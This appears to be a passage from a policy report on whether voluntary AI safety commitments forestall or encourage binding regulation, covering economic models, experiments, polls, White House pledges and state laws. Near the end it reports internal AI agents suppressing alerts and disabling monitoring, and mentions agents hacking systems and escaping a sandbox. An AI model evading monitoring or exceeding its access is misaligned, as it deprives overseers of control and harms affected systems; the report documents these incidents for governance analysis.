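The calculation also leaves out the cost of campaigning, which is central to the model of Maxwell and colleagues. Suppose the public would have to spend 20 on a campaign to keep the chance of the rule at 60%, while a 30% chance requires no campaign. Fighting for the rule then leaves the public with 40, and accepting the voluntary measure leaves it with 44. The company still saves 25, so even strong forestalling benefits both. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* derives conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off once such costs are included. Forestalling a rule is therefore not always bad for the public,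 but a company has no particular reason to stop when it becomes harmful.

### Whether a regulator is ready to act

The model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) also includes boycotts and the passage of time. In this model, self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delays. A company can therefore profit from forestalling regulation even if the rule eventually arrives, because it avoids the cost of complying in the meantime. AI changes so fast that a two-year delay could mean a rule misses several generations of models.

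Who benefits from self-regulation depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists win something they could not have got from the government. With an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid public regulation, which leaves activists worse off and companies better off than if self-regulation had been impossible. In an earlier version, Egorov and Harstad (2015) found that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely if there is no regulator, and public regulation more likely if there is one.

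If Amodei is right that nothing stronger than transparency was possible in 2023 and 2024, the United States resembled the case without a regulator, and voluntary measures were a gain. If Congress or a federal agency was ready to act, the same measures may have deprived the public of a better rule. The model cannot show which description is accurate.

Egorov and Harstad think their results fit the fact that the United States has more activism and self-regulation while Europe has more public regulation. They do, but many other explanations would fit too, including differences in political institutions and public attitudes to business. Better evidence for the pressure claim would show that voluntary measures change what people want from the government.

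### An experiment with voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides some evidence of this kind. "Preempt" here means forestall and does not refer to the doctrine by which US federal law displaces state law. The three Stanford researchers, including Neil Malhotra, who also worked on the Facebook feed experiment, ran experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation organisation Audubon helped them reach the activists, and the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment funded the research.

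Participants first said how strongly they supported various strict environmental rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They were then told about a voluntary programme and asked about the strict rule again. The programmes described varied in depth and breadth. A "deep" programme promised more than a "shallow" one, for example plastic containers with 70% recycled content rather than 30%. A "broad" programme included all the companies in the industry, and a "narrow" one included only half.

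Relatively modest voluntary programmes made ordinary voters, activists and officials less keen on stricter regulation. The effect on activists and officials is important because they are more likely than voters to know what companies have promised, and they do much of the work of getting a rule passed. An activist who loses interest in a ban may stop organising for it, and an official may move on to another problem.

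The researchers also simulated political contests over regulation. Malhotra (2019) reported how often supporters of strict regulation dominated:

| Voluntary programme | Simulated cases in which supporters of regulation dominated |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies take part and promise little | 16% |
| All companies take part and promise a lot | 4% |

Programmes without broad participation reduced support for regulation only slightly. An industry could thus get most of the political benefit by having every company do a little. Malhotra suggested that people may see a programme as a substitute for regulation only when the whole industry joins. He concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", and proposed that outside bodies audit voluntary programmes and tell the public what companies are really doing.

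These percentages describe simulated contests. They do not mean that most respondents changed their minds, or that an actual industry could cut the chance of a law from 68% to 4%. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz also became somewhat more cautious about the importance of broad participation. In their 2017 draft, they wrote that they had seen the effect "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. In the published version, they called it strongest when all companies joined, which leaves room for a weaker effect from narrower programmes.

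The set-up probably made it easier to forestall regulation than it is in practice. Respondents learned about a programme from a neutral source, had no particular reason to doubt that companies would keep their word, and answered straight away. In a real campaign, opponents would point out that 30% recycled content leaves 70% new plastic. Asking the same question before and after the description may also have suggested to respondents that their answer should change.

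### What the result would mean for AI companies

If people respond to AI measures in the same way, embedded evaluators have probably not weakened demand for regulation much so far, because only two companies have announced them. Safety frameworks are more common but not universal. A White House agreement with six leading American companies comes closer to the broad participation that mattered in the experiment.

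The result also suggests that the public may pay little attention to differences in what the experiment calls depth, such as those between Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's terms for its assessors, even though they matter greatly for control. If every frontier company admitted some evaluator on OpenAI's terms, that might reduce demand for a law more than if one company admitted evaluators on much better terms. Responsible Care was similarly broad but shallow within its trade association.

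The comparison may not hold, because using recycled plastic reduces the problem that a ban on plastic is meant to solve, while admitting an evaluator reduces the danger from a model only if the company acts on the findings. Transparency can also reveal that a problem is worse than people thought, as METR's November report on Anthropic did for some readers. The same transparency measure could therefore weaken or strengthen demand for regulation, depending on whether what it uncovers reassures or alarms people.

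### When corporate action increases support for a law

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, concluded that announcements by companies can increase support for legislation, and that the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They conducted two studies of how people react when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. Corporate action might reduce support for legislation by making people think that companies are handling the problem, or increase it by drawing attention to the problem and convincing people that it needs regulation.

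The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes a related project and suggests how this could happen. When a major energy company acknowledges climate change and promises to cut its emissions, its customers and shareholders may become more willing to accept that climate change is real, though they might discount the same claim from an environmental group. The foundation, which also helped fund Dana and Nadler's work, recognises that the promise could also persuade people that no law is necessary.

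The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because the researchers asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler measured support for laws requiring the practice companies had just adopted. Malhotra and colleagues measured support for rules that went much further, such as a ban on plastic packaging after companies had promised to recycle some of it. Both results could therefore be correct. When a restaurant chain switches to cage-free eggs, it shows that the switch is affordable, which is an argument for requiring its competitors to do the same. The switch may also make a more radical law, such as a ban on egg farming, seem less urgent.

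Similarly, AI safety frameworks may have helped bring about laws that require them while reducing interest in a regulator with the power to block releases. If so, defenders and critics of voluntary transparency are each right about a different kind of law. But these experiments were not designed to test this explanation, and the studies differ in other ways. Malhotra and colleagues varied how many companies took part, while the American Bar Foundation's examples concern single companies such as McDonald's. An announcement by one famous company may draw attention to a problem without suggesting that the industry has solved it.

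Political orientation could also matter. People who usually oppose regulation may listen to a company they would expect to oppose it too, while people who distrust business may suspect a trick. The average effect could then hide opposite shifts in the two groups.

A company may even want its voluntary measure to lead to a law. Dana and Nadler mention research suggesting that some companies adopt expensive practices to trigger tougher regulation, which raises their rivals' costs. This would explain why a company that cares only about profit might accept the last row of the illustrative table. It could also explain an AI company's support for mandatory testing, although a company sincerely worried about dangerous models would support the same policy.

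Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* offers evidence that is less formal. Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, classified 1,617 social media comments on cage-free egg announcements by 22 companies. Only three comments said the change was enough. Another 175 criticised what cage-free farming would do for hens, and many people complained that companies were taking too long.

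These comments do not support the idea that a voluntary promise makes people declare a problem solved. But only 15 of the 127 commenters who welcomed the improvement also asked for more, and Faunalytics acknowledged that the others might be satisfied. The comments would look much like this if the promise had forestalled demand for regulation, because people would only have to lose interest in further action, not oppose it. The commenters were also unusually outspoken, and nobody asked them about legislation.

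### What people want from AI regulation

Studies of public opinion on AI have mostly measured what kind of regulation people prefer. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

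Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, covering AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in their aim (protecting people from harm or promoting innovation), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally).

People in all seven countries supported regulating AI. In the experiment, they chose proposals that promoted safety 12 percentage points more often than those that promoted innovation. They also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies, but this gap was only about a quarter as large. The preference for governments came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and those in Brazil slightly preferred companies. For AI at work, the combined sample had no clear preference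 between governments and companies.

Even proposals by technology firms scored above the midpoint when people rated their support for them. This suggests that many people would accept industry-written rules in place of government ones, even if they would prefer the latter. But the question was about who would develop "the proposed regulation", so some respondents may have imagined that companies would draft a rule and the government would enforce it.

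The survey also found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. If these relationships are causal, a company might reduce support for regulation by convincing people that the danger is small, but not by winning their trust. A survey taken at one moment cannot establish whether they are causal. General trust in technology firms also differs from a belief that companies are already dealing with a specific danger, which was closer to what Malhotra and colleagues tested.

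In American polls, voters much prefer government action on AI to voluntary measures. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% of likely voters wanted the government to require a review of the most capable models, and 22% preferred voluntary review. They also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less decided, with 50% favouring required review. Only 16% of all voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate it until Congress did, and another 20% would let states do so indefinitely.

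The institute, which studies the implications of advanced AI, ran and published this poll itself. It surveyed 1,007 people from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. A different sponsor might have chosen other questions, but the preference for required review is too large to be explained by sampling error. It also looks larger than the gap in the conjoint experiment, partly because a direct question makes people concentrate on one choice instead of weighing it against other features.

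A week later, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey that the polling company Verasight ran and sponsored itself, found even higher support. Of 1,690 American adults, 89% wanted to require companies to disclose their safety test results, 89% wanted independent review before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. The disclosure question offered no neutral answer, so people without a firm opinion had to pick a side, which probably inflated the figure.

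Verasight's respondents were also suspicious of the industry. When asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This suspicion could make it harder for companies to forestall regulation with voluntary measures than it was in the experiment on plastic packaging, where people had little reason to question the companies' motives.

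### Why high support does not settle the question

These polls can't show whether voluntary measures have weakened demand for regulation, because they measure only how many people want regulation now, after several years of frameworks, system cards and outside testing. The institute found that 65% of voters prefer required review. Without the voluntary measures, that figure might have been 75%, in which case the measures reduced support by 10 points, or 55%, in which case they raised it by 10.

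Comparing polls over time would not solve this problem, because too much else has changed. Models have become more capable, and people have more experience with them. The American polls also came before the attack on Hugging Face and the promises to embed evaluators. If support has risen since then, the attack could be the reason, even if the promises reduced support somewhat.

The AI Policy Institute's poll contains a hint that people want a strict rule less when a milder one is available. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the data centres would be subject to safety requirements and other rules. These milder options were binding, not voluntary. But forestalling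 regulation depends on the same tendency, and a voluntary programme could have a similar effect if people mistook it for a real safeguard.

National polls may also miss the people with the most influence over regulation. In Verasight's survey, 56% of adults said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. Few of them are likely to know the terms on which METR works at Anthropic, though legislators, their staff and campaigners are more likely to. An arrangement like this could therefore delay regulation by persuading a committee to postpone a bill, without changing the results of public polls.

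Voters can also support regulation without making it a priority. A voter can tell a pollster that review should be compulsory and then vote on the cost of living. Voluntary measures might leave the voter's opinion unchanged but make the issue seem less urgent, and legislators who hear little about it have less reason to act. The lack of a law despite high support does not prove this has happened, since lobbying and party disputes can also block popular bills.

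Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would write the rules, and the polls compared policy options. Neither the study nor the polls compared people who had learned about AI companies' own safety measures with people who had not, so they cannot isolate the effect of those measures. Malhotra and colleagues' design could be adapted to do this. One group would read nothing about voluntary measures, another would read that one company had admitted outside evaluators, and a third would read that every frontier company had done so. Some versions would mention that the companies could redact the evaluators' reports and did not have to act on them, and others would include an alarming finding.

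All participants would then answer questions about two laws, one requiring companies to admit evaluators and another allowing a regulator to block a release. If the results on plastic packaging also hold for AI, support for the power to block releases should fall, especially in the group that read about every company. If Dana and Nadler's results hold, support for compulsory evaluators should rise, at least among some political groups. The study would need to include legislative staff and officials as well as voters, because staff and officials are the most likely to be considering a voluntary arrangement when they decide whether to pursue a bill.

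## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

AI companies have signed safety pledges at the White House twice in three years, both times while Washington was also considering binding rules. Joe Biden's administration secured the first pledges in July 2023 and said it wanted regulation as well. Donald Trump's administration secured the second in September 2026, after months of fighting state AI laws. If pledges displace laws, the effect should be easier to see under Biden, because a government that already opposes regulation does not need pledges as a reason to avoid it.

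### What the companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. Test models, with outside help, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a thief would need to copy them.
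4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July 2023 pledges covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In a September fact sheet, copied on Longterm Wiki, the White House likewise described the pledges as steps to take while it "moves urgently on regulatory action".

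*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only information the company had published. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the pledges caused many of the disagreements.

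On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (One passage in the study puts this average at 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

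A zero means the team found no public proof. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish anything. Some high scores are also too generous. Watermarking averaged 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received full marks.

The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, for example, but they also had a marketing reason to do so. The White House set up no monitoring, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies in any future scheme report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment.

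### What became of Biden's rules

In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Federal agencies also wrote voluntary guidance on preventing misuse and managing risks, described in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

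Trump revoked the binding order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary pledges. They were written to last until federal regulations on the same issues come into force. None have, so the companies should still be keeping the pledges, although no official checks whether they do.

The timing is evidence against displacement, at least in the executive branch, because the administration took the pledges and then imposed a related duty. It is weaker evidence about Congress. Senators had discussed licences for AI in May 2023, but Congress never created them. The pledges may have made a law seem less urgent, but Congress had not passed one before the pledges either. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

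### The voluntary review of new models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The announcement alarmed Trump administration officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and the White House began to back some safety measures. Anthropic's voluntary disclosure had increased the pressure for government action.

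Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early draft of the order would have made government review of new models mandatory. By May the plan was largely voluntary and allowed up to 90 days for the review. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but pulled out, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Gorge News Center's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that he had taken calls from technology executives and David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the review to 30 days.

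The National Security Agency, in consultation with other agencies, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its new model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and officials can help choose those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules protect the developer's information.

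Developers can decline to take part, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release even if they find something alarming. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks called the shorter review "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He expected the review to apply only to models that were a large step forward in hacking ability, such as Mythos.

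The government does have other ways to pressure a company. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. A company in that position might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

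In August, the administration finalised the terms on which the government would examine the most dangerous AI models, but it had not published those terms by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Even if such a review were compulsory, companies might still control the release decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan for mandatory federal testing in which the testers could not block a release. Developers could also go ahead if the testing agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly constrain them.

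### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

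Each signatory agreed to four steps:

1. Monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

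The accord is not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. The chemical industry wrote its Responsible Care codes in much the same way. A company could probably satisfy the third step by giving METR wide access or by hiring a consultant for a narrow review.

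The accord is stronger in one respect than the published terms for embedded evaluators, because it commits companies to fixing the problems their reviewers identify. But the board committee decides whether the company has fixed them, and it answers to no one outside the company for that decision.

| Question | 2023 pledges | Federal model review | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The pledges list eight subjects, often so vaguely that each company can interpret them. | The National Security Agency sets the threshold for models. | Each company designs its own controls within a few broad subjects. |
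| Who controls access? | The company. | The company, which can decline the review. | The company, which works with an auditor that no public body appoints. |
| Who decides on publication? | The company, which promised to report on capabilities and limits. | Nondisclosure rules restrict what officials can reveal. | The auditor reports to the board. None of the four steps requires a public report. |
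| What must follow a bad finding? | Nothing specific, and no penalty applies. | Nothing. The order gives officials no power to block a release. | The company promises to fix the problem, but nobody can enforce this. |
| Who can change or end it? | A company can stop complying without a legal penalty. | The president can change the order, and a company can refuse to take part. | A company can withdraw without a legal penalty. |

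### Whether the pledges gave Trump a reason not to regulate

The administration itself linked the accord to its dislike of regulation. On the morning of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. Hours later he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but called the accord only "a start".

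However, the administration had opposed binding rules long before any of the six companies signed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these as attempts to preempt state laws without a statute to support them.

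The clearest example comes from Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Much of what the bill required resembled what the largest companies were already doing voluntarily, but the administration did not want to make even that compulsory.

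The opposition came before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused it. Earlier voluntary measures, such as safety frameworks and the 2023 pledges, could have contributed. But when Trump postponed the June order, he said he feared for America's lead over China, and the order refers to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Neither explanation depends on companies already behaving well.

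The case for displacement is stronger in the months after Mythos, when the administration was less certain of its position. If officials could draft a mandatory review in the spring, the summer's hacking incidents might have led them to consider one again. The accord let Trump respond to those incidents without a new rule. Basu says it formalised self-regulation as Washington's answer to the failures. On this view, Trump accepted a voluntary measure in place of a binding one that had been at least conceivable a few months earlier.

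Lobbying also helps explain the change between the spring drafts and the June order. CyberScoop reported that industry members and Sacks had argued that the earlier text would overburden American businesses. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes the head of the Business Software Alliance, which represents major software and AI developers, welcoming the order's "voluntary and phased approach". Companies' willingness to take part may have made the voluntary compromise easier to reach, but the reporting does not show that Trump would have signed a mandatory order if they had been unwilling.

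### The FRONTIER Act and the companies' own calls for rules

Members of Congress proposed federal oversight of AI before the companies signed the accord. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before the most powerful models could go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives with two more members from each party. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

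These developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to audits by licensed organisations. The government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work proved unreliable. A forum post about the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, says a developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* says the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

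The bill would require several things that companies now do by choice, but it would still leave most release decisions to them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Some companies want binding rules too. Amodei called in June for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, which goes further than the FRONTIER Act. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Liccardo thought this part of the debate could move quickly. This fits the idea that voluntary measures build support for laws requiring them, but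 it is also consistent with companies steering Congress towards the duties they find easiest to accept.

A company may also want a federal law because it could block stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A wider draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators opposed that suspension, warning that the industry would use it in court against state measures.

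Technology companies have fought some of those state measures through their trade associations. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue that the association, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI.

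The association's president, Matt Schruers, argues that a single standard would help small businesses, which find it hardest to comply with many different laws. That argument is reasonable, and a company can sincerely want both strong rules and uniform ones. But a call for "national regulation" does not show which the company wants more. Support for a federal law that lets states go further would be better evidence that it wants to be held accountable.

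### Developments since October

Congress may soon give companies a chance to show whether they would support such a law. Democrats won control of the House in the November elections, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that are more protective. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

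The revision came seven weeks after the accord and would make the bill stricter, so the accord does not seem to have weakened Trahan's interest in binding rules. The election is a more likely reason for the change than the companies' promises. One sponsor's persistence is also weak evidence of how the rest of Congress will vote.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto the bill and cite the accord as a reason, and members could cite it to explain voting against the bill. That would be more direct evidence of displacement than anything the two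 rounds of pledges have produced so far.

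## Voluntary disclosure turned into law

While Congress debated federal rules, California, New York and the European Union made publishing a safety framework a legal duty. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that does not have one or does not follow it. These laws are the best evidence for the complement view, because companies can no longer freely drop a practice they invented.

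### How California made the framework compulsory

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recalls that eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, arguing that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). That argument does not depend on companies already behaving well, so it is not evidence that their voluntary frameworks caused the veto.

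Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53. KQED reported that legislators softened the bill to overcome industry resistance. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the law reflects the experts' report.

The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted. They must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the law also prohibits misleading statements about whether they follow the framework.

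SB 53 also created legal duties that companies' voluntary commitments had not. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. They may not retaliate against staff who report serious risks, and must give staff an anonymous way to report them. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, a legal information page, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

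The company still chooses what its framework requires. California State Assembly staff wrote in an analysis that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. That version required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, and the final law takes the same approach. A company therefore has to respect its own threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, but it can set that threshold high.

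The law is similarly loose about models that a company uses internally. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about these models to disclose. It suggests, for example, that companies report how long their models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Without such details, a company can file its summaries on time but give officials very little information.

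The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety commitments, Fortune reported. The complaint concerned a possible violation of the law, whereas a few months earlier it would have concerned only a broken promise.

### New York and the European Union

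New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and also lets developers set the thresholds. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, and they must examine four kinds of risk named in the Code.

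Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model, evaluate it, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California and New York have not given any agency a comparable power to overrule a release decision. The Commission's experience with X suggests that even a regulator with strong powers can take years to use them.

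### One document for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of what companies write when the law requires a framework. OpenAI uses it to meet its duties in California and as the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code.

The law widened the document's scope in one respect. The EU Code requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, so the new document covers influence operations and election interference, although OpenAI had dropped political campaigning from its voluntary framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory," sets no tiers for it, and expects to deal with most manipulation by monitoring models after release.

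For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI defines three tiers. A model reaches the second if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, which is sensible because each new model would otherwise raise the baseline for the next. It runs tests before release, but the results alone do not determine whether a model has reached the tier. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on that, then decides whether its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. If they do not, it must add more before releasing the model. A regulator in California can check whether OpenAI followed these steps, but the law does not set an acceptable level of risk for judging OpenAI's decision.

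The tiers for loss of control give OpenAI even more discretion. A model at the second tier can reliably avoid detection, and OpenAI's examples include finding and exploiting gaps in monitoring. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This resembles OpenAI's example, but one such discovery may not show that the agents can "reliably" avoid detection. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the tier, and it states that most of these tiers may change substantially.

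Much of the remaining wording is cautious. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. It analyses each incident to decide whether it must be reported. Its legal department decides which changes to the document are necessary and oversees them. Such caution can be expected under a law that punishes broken promises but not vague ones, since each firm commitment creates a way to break the law. OpenAI's more ambitious practices remain in the Preparedness Framework. If only the governance framework counts as the one California requires, OpenAI largely decides which of its promises the state can enforce.

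The rules on revision are a clearer improvement. OpenAI must present material changes to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. It also reviews the whole document at least once a year. Zhu found that many companies had weakened commitments without disclosing it. A company that does this now risks breaking the law, provided the commitment is in a document the law covers.

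### From disclosure to audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a duty that the other two states left out. A company will then no longer be the only judge of whether it follows its framework. California came close to requiring such audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* makes clear that no AI company needs an audit to do business in the state, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that audits are now compulsory.

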